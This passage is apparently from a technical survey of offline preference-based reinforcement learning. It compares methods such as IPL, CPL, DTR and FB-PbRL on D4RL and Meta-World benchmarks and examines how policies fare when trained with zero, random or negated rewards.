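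Standard offline algorithms receive a reward for each step, but a judge gives one verdict on many steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze how this affects the amount of data needed. They begin with a simpler kind of feedback, where each trajectory gets one noisy score whose expected value is its total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, learns the per-step rewards, a pessimistic value function and a policy together. It needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy, where C measures per-step coverage.

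Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm given only one score per trajectory needs at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case. With per-step rewards, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². A task ten times as long may therefore need 10,000 times as many trajectories instead of 1,000. The hard cases in the proof have predictable transitions, one state per step and only two actions, so the extra factor of H comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

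OPAC's guarantee depends on H, C and the number of trajectories in the same way when Bradley–Terry comparisons replace scores. The guarantee for comparisons also includes constants for the preference model, which could be large for the same reason as κ. The matching lower bound applies to scores, and Ren and Xie don't prove one for comparisons.

Per-step coverage is sufficient here, but not for Zhan and colleagues, because they allow the two trajectories in a pair to come from different sources. Ren and Xie require both to come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. If the state doesn't record the first action, such a policy can't produce the linked recordings described above, because a policy that picks a and b equally often at both steps will sometimes pick a twice. If the state does record the first action, then "a, then a" has no per-step coverage in those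 recordings, and the condition correctly fails. Real datasets may not satisfy the single-policy assumption. D4RL's medium-replay data, for example, come from many successive versions of a policy.

The result also requires that a trajectory's total reward be the sum of its step rewards. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the data record only the overall outcome. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can then double with each additional step. For 20 steps, a learner may need more than 260,000 trajectories before its expected success rate is within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible. The usual pipeline partly avoids needing so much data because its judges compare short segments from the middle of recordings, so each judgment covers fewer steps.

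### Limiting the stitching in practice

The usual pipeline gives IQL a single learned reward without any measure of its uncertainty. Even an ensemble's predictions are usually averaged, so if three networks give the crouch 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the offline algorithm receives only 0.5. Using the lowest prediction would be a crude form of FREEHAND's worst case, provided that the networks share a zero point. OPRIDE's lower discount factor protects the policy less directly, by reducing the influence of errors in distant rewards.

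Tu and colleagues instead restrict how the policy combines recordings. In their example, the recorded routes are s₁→s₃→s₅, s₁→s₄→s₆, s₂→s₄→s₅ and s₂→s₄→s₆. The best route from s₁ goes through s₃, but the reward network gives the step from s₄ to s₅ a reward of 3 instead of the true 2. An algorithm like IQL can join the first step of one recording to the last step of another, so it chooses s₁→s₄→s₅, a worse route that was never recorded. A method that considers only complete recorded routes from s₁ still chooses the one through s₃.

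Their method, *in-dataset trajectory return regularisation* (DTR), is a compromise between the two. The policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and the total reward the recording later collected. When given a high total as input, it imitates the better recordings. An overrated step still inflates the totals of recordings that contain it, but not the totals of other recordings that pass through the same state.

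DTR also trains a Q-function and adds it to the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal L_\pi=\mathcal L_{\text{DT}}-\lambda(\text{step})\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

L_DT is the imitation loss and â is the policy's action. The weight λ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to imitate good recordings and only later to combine them. When running, the policy generates actions for five target returns and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

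With Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, while IQL averaged 73.3 and the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 77.4. Keeping λ constant in proportion to the Q-values lowered DTR's average to 79.6. On six Adroit datasets, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1.

Less stitching doesn't by itself improve performance. A Decision Transformer without a Q-function averaged only 67.5 on the locomotion datasets, below IQL. Tu and colleagues also prove a performance bound, but it doesn't cover DTR, because it applies to an algorithm that plans against a worst-case reward, as FREEHAND does, and DTR uses a normalised average.

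It is also unclear how much of DTR's gain comes from handling reward errors better. Almost half of its lead over IQL on locomotion comes from the hopper's medium dataset, where DTR scored 90.7 and IQL scored 50.8. On that dataset, Shin and colleagues found that AWR did slightly better with a constant reward than with the true one. DTR's advantage there may therefore come mostly from how it imitates the recordings.

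## Methods that do without a separate reward model

DTR limits the harm a wrong reward can do. Other methods remove the reward network and use the labels to train a Q-function or a policy directly. This saves some tuning, but these methods still face many of the same ambiguities as the usual pipeline because they learn from the same labels and recordings.

### The dispute over the reward network

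The usual pipeline trains up to four networks: the reward model, one or two critics (the networks that estimate values) and the policy. Hejna and Sadigh argue that errors in the reward model pass to the critic and then to the policy. The reward model also needs its own size, learning rate and stopping point.

Critics also doubt that people judge clips by adding up rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on Knox and colleagues' finding that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. An, Lee and colleagues found in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) that a reward learned for the hopper matched the true reward poorly. Kang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reward* (2023) that one number per step may not be enough to describe the behaviour a judge wants.

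The main argument for keeping a separate reward model is that the reward is useful in its own right. Researchers can inspect it before training a policy, as Kim and colleagues did when they plotted their maze reward. They can also give the same reward to several offline algorithms, as Yuan and colleagues did, to see whether a bad result comes from the algorithm. The reward network can also score every transition in the dataset, including those the judge never saw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that summed reward describes human preferences less well than the alternatives do, but think it remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler and so much research builds on it.

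### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh's method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), relies on the fact that a Q-function already implies a reward. Rearranging the equation that defines Q gives

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 50 and leads to a state worth 50, then with γ = 0.99 its implied reward is 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. IPL adds up the implied rewards in each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training adjusts Q until the preferred segments tend to have higher totals. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so a separate reward network would be redundant.

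The version that Hejna and Sadigh tested takes the rest of its training from implicit Q-learning (IQL). It alternates between fitting Q to the labels and fitting V to an expectile of Q, using both labelled and unlabelled transitions. Because V gives more weight to the better recorded actions, Q gradually comes to reflect a better policy than the one that generated the data. Weighted imitation then produces the policy, as in IQL.

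The undetermined zero point causes more trouble here than in the usual pipeline. If every implied reward rises by 1, the predicted preferences stay the same, but with γ = 0.99 the Q-values rise by 100 in a task that never ends. Policy improvement tends to push values up, and only IPL's penalty on squared rewards keeps them from rising. Removing the penalty hurt performance on locomotion and on robot-arm data from operators of mixed skill, where the score fell from 87.2 to 52.6 for lifting an object and from 57.6 to 13.8 for moving a can.

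Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward that minimises the penalised Bradley–Terry loss. In theory, it therefore learns the same policy as a two-stage pipeline with a penalised reward. IPL uses one fewer network, but it still assumes that judges add up rewards.

On the eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets with Kim and colleagues' human labels, IPL averaged 79.2, the same as the Preference Transformer's published average. MR averaged higher, at 83.7, after Hejna and Sadigh tuned it. Most of MR's lead comes from the hopper medium-expert dataset, where MR scored 103.0 and IPL scored 74.5.

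Hejna and Sadigh also report that IPL's results vary less between runs than MR's, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. But this difference comes entirely from the hopper medium-replay dataset, where MR's standard deviation was 35.0. On the other seven datasets, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for MR. These results are therefore weak evidence that removing the reward network makes training more stable.

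With scripted labels on five Meta-World tasks, the two methods were again close. MR's average success rate was 44.0% with 500 comparisons and 60.3% with 4,000, compared with 40.7% and 62.6% for IPL. IPL uses 20% fewer parameters than MR and replaces the reward network's settings with a single one, the strength of the penalty. But its implied reward keeps changing while the policy trains, which Hejna and Sadigh say sometimes makes learning less stable.

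### Contrastive Preference Learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) replaces the summed-reward assumption with the regret model of Knox and colleagues. Let A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) be the advantage of an action under the best policy, so that a mistake has a negative advantage. The *regret* of a segment is the total size of its mistakes. The model gives the probability of a preference as

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)}$$

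In the grid example, one clip has two steps towards the goal and the other has two steps directly away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the regret model without discounting, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step directly away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to come back. The advantages therefore total 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second, so the regret model gives the first a 98% chance of being preferred.

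Learning A* would normally require a value function. CPL avoids this by using *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the policy also earns a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions random. The best policy π* then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Hejna and colleagues substitute the log-probability of the policy being trained for the advantage. If σ⁺ is the preferred segment and σ⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

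$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose each segment has one step, α is 1, and the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2. The predicted probability of that preference is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Training raises the probability of preferred actions relative to rejected ones through ordinary supervised learning, with no reward or value function. The zero-point problem also disappears, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1 and so can't all rise together.

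CPL learns about long-term consequences only from the preference labels, so the judges must have a good idea of where the actions in a clip lead. In the usual pipeline, the offline algorithm works out these consequences by adding up rewards along the recordings.

If people do judge by regret, the usual pipeline estimates the advantage but treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. Hejna and colleagues prove that in the maximum-entropy setting, using the exact advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policy as the true reward. The wrong preference model therefore needn't make the policy worse, although errors in the advantage estimate still could.

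CPL makes strong assumptions about coverage. Hejna and colleagues prove that it recovers the best policy given unlimited labels that follow the regret model, but their proof assumes that its predictions are correct for every possible pair of segments. With limited data, policies can have the same loss even if they give different probabilities to actions missing from the comparisons. Suppose a state has three actions, and the judge has compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit the labels perfectly, and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which favor the action the judge never saw.

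To prevent this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's log-probability by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss in this example is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. The policy then tends to choose actions from the labelled segments, which helps only if those segments contain good actions.

The main experiment used six Meta-World tasks. Hejna and colleagues recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. They computed regret labels using an agent trained until it always succeeded. With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods, including a version of MR with IQL, on five of the six tasks. With 2,500 segments but labels for every pair, CPL again did best on five tasks. When the policies learned from images, CPL did better than MR on four tasks with all pairs labelled, but the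 two were similar on most tasks with 10,000 comparisons. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 for MR.

These results depend on far more labels than most offline studies use. Labelling every pair of 2,500 segments takes about 3.1 million comparisons. Even the binary search that Choi and colleagues use would take roughly 28,000 comparisons. The labels also follow CPL's own preference model, so the experiment can't show whether people judge segments this way.

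Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human labels, using Kim and colleagues' 100 or 500 comparisons for each of four locomotion datasets. These were too few for CPL alone, so they first trained a network to predict preferences between whole segments and used it to label more pairs. CPL averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for MR and 88.1 for the Preference Transformer. It did worst on walker2d medium-replay, where it scored 48.3 and MR scored 71.6. They suspect that the labels for that dataset don't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

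### Three other replacements for the reward network

Kang and colleagues' method, OPPO, replaces the reward with a vector that represents preferred behaviour. One network compresses each recorded trajectory into a vector, and a policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from it. The preference labels are used to move the preferred-behaviour vector towards those of preferred trajectories and away from those of rejected ones. At test time, the policy receives this vector and imitates the behaviour it represents. With scripted labels, OPPO averaged 79.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. A Decision Transformer averaged 75.9 with a learned reward and 79.4 with the true one. But OPPO's hopper results used 50,000 labels per dataset, and with 500 its average on the three hopper datasets fell from 94.4 to 83.6.

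An and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaces the reward network with one that predicts which of two whole segments a judge would prefer. An extra loss term keeps the prediction near 50% when the two segments overlap almost completely. The predictor then labels random pairs from the full dataset, and the policy learns to choose actions closer to those in the preferred segment than those in the rejected one. With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets, against 67.8 for the Preference Transformer with IQL. On two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen, it averaged 75.7, against 48.0 for the Preference Transformer and 52.6 for IQL with the true reward. Since DPPO beat even IQL with the true reward there, its advantage probably comes from how it trains the policy. An and colleagues suggest that learning values is difficult when an action has 24 dimensions.

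In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep the offline algorithm but replace the reward network with a rule that gives +1 to every step in a preferred segment and −1 to every step in a rejected one. They prove that if each state-action pair appears only once and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, no other rewards fit the labels better, because the loss always falls as the preferred segment's total reward rises relative to the rejected one's. They report that results were often comparable to training the same algorithm with true rewards, and usually better than recent preference-based methods. The rule gives +1 even to a bad step in a preferred segment, so the offline algorithm has to average out such errors across similar states. It also can't label recordings that the judge never compared, which a reward network could score.

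### Learning behaviours first and using preferences to choose

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first use the unlabelled recordings to learn what the agent could do, then look at the preferences. Their method, FB-PbRL, builds on the *successor measure*, which describes how much time an agent will spend in each state after taking an action and then following a given policy, with later visits counting for less, as later rewards do. Suppose a hopper's action leads to 60 discounted steps upright and 40 on the ground. The action's Q-value is 60 if each step upright is worth 1 and each step on the ground 0, and −40 if they are worth 0 and −1. Once the successor measure is known, finding the Q-values for a new reward therefore takes only multiplication and addition.

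A table of future visits to every state would be impossibly large, so FB-PbRL approximates it with two networks. The *backward* network B turns each state into a vector, and the *forward* network F summarises where an action leads. A task is also a vector, z, and the Q-value of an action for that task is

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

Pretraining on many randomly chosen values of z produces a whole family of policies. The preferences then only have to pick out a good z. If b⁺ and b⁻ are the averages of B over the preferred and rejected segments, the search minimises

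$$-\log\frac{\exp(z^{\top}b^{+})}{\exp(z^{\top}b^{+})+\exp(z^{\top}b^{-})}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward of zᵀB(s), with each segment's total divided by its length. FB-PbRL thus has an implicit reward but no separate reward network. The labels determine only the few hundred numbers in z, because the features B(s) come from the unlabelled data. The best z may lie far from those used in pretraining, so the full method then adjusts both networks and the policy along with z.

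Because pessimistic algorithms can do well on D4RL without a good reward, Yang and colleagues tested mainly on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. The data came from agents that explored without a task. Each task had five million transitions and 2,000 scripted comparisons of 200-step segments. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000. Two of the published cheetah averages don't match the individual task scores, so the table uses averages calculated from those scores.

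| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Point mass in a maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPPO | 202 | 242 | 309 | 16 |
| OPPO | 251 | 247 | 569 | 24 |
| OPRL, with a separate reward | 276 | 254 | 631 | 338 |
| FB-PbRL, search for z only | 424 | 533 | 663 | 69 |
| FB-PbRL, full method | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |
| FB networks with a separate Bradley–Terry reward | 537 | 601 | 714 | not reported |

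DPPO and OPPO both do worse than OPRL in all four groups, so avoiding a reward network does not by itself explain FB-PbRL's success. For the last row, Yang and colleagues kept the pretrained networks but adapted them with a separate learned reward. This version retained nearly two-thirds of FB-PbRL's lead over OPRL on the first three groups, so most of the gain seems to come from learning about the environment before using the labels.

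FB-PbRL also compares well with methods that receive true rewards. For this test, Yang and colleagues cut 400 segments of 25 steps (10,000 transitions) from the recordings and paired them repeatedly to make 2,000 comparisons. FB-PbRL averaged 668 across the 16 tasks, while the original forward-backward method averaged 516 with true rewards for 10,000 transitions. The original method didn't adjust its networks to each task, however, so the difference doesn't show that preferences are more informative than rewards. On the quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's score by only about 10%.

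Pretraining can't make up for missing data. In the maze, FB-PbRL averaged 927 when the goal was at the top left, where the point mass starts, but only 6 when the goal was at the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scarcity of recorded data from that part of the maze.

The results with human labels are more mixed. On the pen task, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 to DPPO's 76.3 with recordings of human demonstrations, but 89.0 to DPPO's 75.1 with recordings that include a policy trained to imitate people. On Choi and colleagues' human-labelled button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE, which uses a separate reward model, 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

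## Results when the rewards are zero, constant, random or negated

A policy's score is evidence about the learned reward only if a bad reward would have led to a lower score. Researchers can check this by replacing the rewards with ones that contain no information about the task, training the same algorithm on the same data, and scoring the policy with the true reward. The score barely drops on many standard datasets but falls sharply on others, and the size of the drop depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

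### Zero and constant rewards

Shin and colleagues trained policies on 17 D4RL datasets with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average reward. They used four algorithms from 2019 and 2020: AWR, CQL, BCQ and BEAR. BCQ and BEAR learn Q-values but keep the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. The table gives returns for AWR and CQL, averaged over three runs.

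| Dataset | AWR, true | AWR, average | AWR, zero | CQL, true | CQL, average | CQL, zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 1,709.9 | 2,205.4 | 2,098.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 2,484.2 | 1,970.3 | 563.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 5,546.9 | 5,130.2 | 5,037.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | 5,602.9 | 1,145.4 | −512.2 |
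| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 3,140.7 | −281.5 | −158.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 107.9 | 34.3 | 19.6 |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 156.1 | 98.1 | 50.5 |

AWR scored slightly higher with the average reward than with the true reward on both hopper datasets in the table, and less than 3% lower on halfcheetah-medium. In the medium maze, its return fell from 134.6 with the true reward to 30.5 with the average reward, below the 44.8 that random actions get. The maze data contains trajectories to many different places, and only the reward identifies which one is the goal.

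AWR with zero rewards is ordinary behaviour cloning, so its zero column is also a cloning baseline. On the four medium and medium-replay datasets in the table, the true reward improved on that baseline by only 5% to 20%, so AWR had little to lose from a wrong reward. CQL makes more use of the reward, so a wrong one can reduce its return more. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, its return with zero rewards was below that of a random policy (−285.8). On halfcheetah-random, where AWR fails even with the true reward, CQL's return was 3,140.7 with the true reward, but it lost all of that when the reward was removed.

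Shin and colleagues tested OPRL on the five datasets where they judged that AWR needed the reward. The evidence for this judgment is good for the two mazes and flow-merge. For kitchen-complete, the returns, which the paper rounds to the nearest 0.1, are 0.3 with the true reward, 0.3 with zero reward and 0.2 with the average reward.

Some of the AWR runs also seem to have failed whatever the reward. With the true reward, AWR returned 669.9 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, far below its 4,096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, although half of the medium-expert data comes from an expert. BCQ reached 10,905.8 on the medium-expert data. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR returned 467.8 and BEAR 11,329.1. If a policy trained with the true reward fails, a similar return with zero reward is no evidence that the reward doesn't matter. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often give expert performance on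 expert data. BEAR's results on halfcheetah-expert support this, with returns of 11,268.9 for the average reward and 10,627.6 for zero reward, but AWR's don't.

The paper's tables also have a column headed "RANDOM", which almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, not one trained on random rewards. Its value is −285.8 for all five halfcheetah datasets and all four algorithms, and policies trained on different data would be very unlikely to agree to one decimal place. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as having tested random rewards.

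### Five algorithms and three wrong rewards

Li and colleagues did test random rewards, in a much larger study of about 16,000 policies, about 6,600 of which were trained only to choose settings. They replaced the true reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or with its negative. The negated reward penalizes a hopper more the faster it moves forward and the longer it stays up.

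The experiments used IQL, CQL, PSPI, ATAC and the Decision Transformer (DT). PSPI trains a policy against a critic that estimates the lowest value the policy could have, given the recordings. ATAC's critic estimates the lowest value the policy could have relative to the behaviour in the recordings. DT imitates recordings that match a target return, which was drawn from the top 10% of recordings as ranked by the wrong reward. With negated rewards, the target therefore matched the recordings that were worst under the true reward.

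The table shows normalised scores for four of the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, averaged over ten runs. The rows marked "falls removed" come from a control experiment discussed below.

| Dataset (cloning score) | Reward | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | DT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| hopper-medium (53.3) | True | 84.8 | 94.5 | 57.4 | 85.0 | 62.4 |
| | True, falls removed | 88.1 | 87.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 | not run |
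| | Zero | 94.0 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| | Random | 92.3 | 92.7 | 59.0 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| | Negated | 91.5 | 89.4 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 62.6 |
| hopper-expert (110.6) | True | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.3 | 101.2 | 107.2 |
| | True, falls removed | 111.4 | 110.9 | 24.3 | 0.6 | not run |
| | Zero | 110.9 | 111.1 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 107.7 |
| | Random | 110.7 | 111.1 | 73.5 | 0.7 | 108.5 |
| | Negated | 110.9 | 111.0 | 48.5 | 66.0 | 109.0 |
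| hopper-medium-replay (26.7) | True | 101.5 | 101.4 | 61.0 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| | True, falls removed | 99.4 | 99.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 | not run |
| | Zero | 65.7 | 32.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 60.7 |
| | Random | 77.2 | 46.9 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 67.8 |
| | Negated | 48.1 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 68.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert (67.9) | True | 91.5 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| | Zero | 46.4 | 52.6 | 56.5 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
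| | Random | 44.9 | 49.8 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| | Negated | 41.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 78.3 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one. With zero rewards, its hopper stayed up for an average of 999.7 of 1,000 steps. The recordings last only 457 steps on average and the cloned policy lasted 541, so imitating the average recording can't explain ATAC's result.

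ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer each beat behavior cloning by at least three points under all three wrong rewards on six of the ten hopper and walker2d datasets. IQL and CQL did so on none of the ten. They sometimes beat cloning with one wrong reward but lost to it with another, as CQL did on hopper-medium.

On expert data, the successful algorithms only match behavior cloning, which already scores close to the best possible. With wrong rewards, all five algorithms reached expert level on walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert, but IQL and CQL fell well short on hopper-expert.

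On datasets other than medium-replay, the Decision Transformer's scores hardly depend on the reward. When every reward is zero, its target return is always zero, so it can only imitate the data. Yet it scored 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay, where behavior cloning scored 26.7. One possible reason is that it receives the last 20 steps as input, while the cloned policy receives only the current state. A policy trained on wrong rewards can therefore beat the cloning baseline just by imitating the data better.

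### Where wrong rewards fail

The medium-replay datasets contain behaviour from many stages of training, much of it poor. On the hopper dataset, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to between 48.1 and 77.2 with wrong ones, and PSPI's fell from 101.4 to between 31.0 and 46.9. These scores are still above behaviour cloning's, but they can overstate how well the hopper hops. With negated rewards, PSPI's hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, a return of about 990. The true reward includes 1 for each upright step, so a hopper would get roughly the same score by standing still.

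The same thing probably happened on hopper-random, where ATAC scored 30.5 with negated rewards and 5.6 with the true rewards. The recordings last 22 steps on average, but the negated-reward policy stayed upright for 959 steps. Its return was only slightly higher than the number of steps it stayed upright, so it had learned to stand but hardly to move forward.

Half-cheetah episodes never end early, and policies trained with wrong rewards rarely outperform behavior cloning on them. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL scored between 49.4 and 57.2 with the true reward and between 34.7 and 43.5 with wrong ones, while behavior cloning scored 42.2. On halfcheetah-random, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and 1.0 or less with wrong ones.

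The clearest failure was on halfcheetah-medium-expert. With negated rewards, those four algorithms scored between 37.9 and 42.4, well below cloning. This is about the level of the weaker half of the data, since the recordings in halfcheetah-medium average 40.7. The policies successfully optimised the wrong reward by choosing the slower of two recorded ways of running. The Decision Transformer was again an exception, scoring 78.3.

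### Missing falls and tuning with the true reward

When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they deleted every transition in which a hopper or walker2d robot falls. If these transitions stay in the dataset, a policy can remain within the recorded data by falling. D4RL also stores a placeholder instead of the real next state for them. The main runs with true rewards kept the falls, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the reward.

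The control experiment used the true reward with the falls removed. ATAC and PSPI changed little on most datasets, but IQL and CQL often collapsed. Li and colleagues report that CQL with wrong rewards "almost fails completely on all walker2d datasets". Their scores for CQL suggest a different cause:

| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
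| walker2d-medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 |

With the falls missing, CQL failed on three of these datasets even with the true reward, so the wrong rewards may not have made its performance any worse. CQL didn't fail on walker2d-expert. Li and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes less stable when no episode ends.

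This matters for preference research, which usually uses IQL and leaves the falls in the data. IQL scored 16.5 on hopper-medium-replay with zero rewards, but only 6.1 with the true reward and no falls. The low zero-reward score therefore doesn't prove that IQL needs a good reward there, and the experiment can't show how IQL would perform in the usual pipeline if the learned reward were useless.

Removing the falls from the data also gives the algorithm information about the task, because no remaining action leads to a fall. On hopper-random, this change alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which explains much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards.

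Another advantage came from tuning. For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one whose policy scored best on the true reward. Someone with only a wrong reward couldn't do this. Li and colleagues then trained ten new policies with the chosen setting, which avoids reporting lucky runs, but they chose it from only two trial runs per setting. On hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tr ​ial runs and 58.8 in the new ones.

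Tuning may also explain why the two studies got different results for CQL on halfcheetah-medium-replay. With zero rewards, Shin and colleagues got a policy worse than random, while Li and colleagues got a score of 34.2, close to the 35.9 from cloning. Li and colleagues set CQL's penalty strength α to 0.1 for the true reward and 100 for all the wrong ones. A penalty that strong pushes the policy towards imitation, which is sensible when the reward is useless, but choosing such a penalty requires knowing this in advance.

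### Meta-World

For each of 15 Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 trajectories from a scripted expert and 100 from the same expert with random noise added to its actions. They tested the policies on goals that didn't appear in the recordings. The table shows the published success rates averaged over the 15 tasks, which came to 71% for cloning.

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
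|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Wrong rewards lowered scores only slightly here, except for negated rewards with IQL. But even with the true reward, the best algorithm beat cloning by only about two points on average, so a good reward can barely help on these datasets.

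Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Cloning succeeded at inserting a peg 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with wrong ones. IQL's success at the same task fell from 60% to 11% with negated rewards. Cloning succeeded at opening a drawer 88% of the time, while ATAC's success fell from 72% with the true reward to 35% with zero reward. ATAC's success at inserting an object by hand fell similarly, from 80% to 36%.

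These results also depend on a change to the benchmark. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps, whether or not the robot solves the task. Li and colleagues ended the episode when the robot reached the goal and flagged the last state as terminal. A learner can use this flag to identify where recordings ended in success, even if all the rewards are zero. They note that data from the unmodified environment wouldn't generally favour good behaviour in this way, so the results may not apply to other Meta-World datasets.

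ATAC and PSPI still learned to finish most tasks when trained on the negated reward. Rescaling the true reward to run from −1 to 0 makes this result more striking, because the negated reward then runs from 0 to 1 and a failed attempt collects more of it by lasting longer.

### Zero rewards for part of the data

An earlier study, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), replaced only some of the rewards. It kept the true reward for a small set of transitions and gave every other transition a reward of zero, the lowest possible value. The study used CQL, and its hopper experiments had 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

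| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero for the rest | True reward for all |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

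Adding expert recordings with zero rewards helped a great deal, even when the labelled data came from a random policy. In that case, only the random policy's transitions had positive rewards, so the rewards favoured the worse behaviour. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, giving the unlabelled data zero rewards led to worse results than leaving it out.

Yu and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off: more data reduces sampling error, but wrong rewards add bias. In their performance bound, the sampling error grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and the bias with 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100, so a large amount of extra data can be worth some bias in long tasks. The bias lowers performance most when the labelled data are mediocre and the unlabelled data are both worse and more varied. Keeping only the unlabelled transitions with high estimated Q-values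 raised the score in the medium-and-random case from 9.9 to 33.2.

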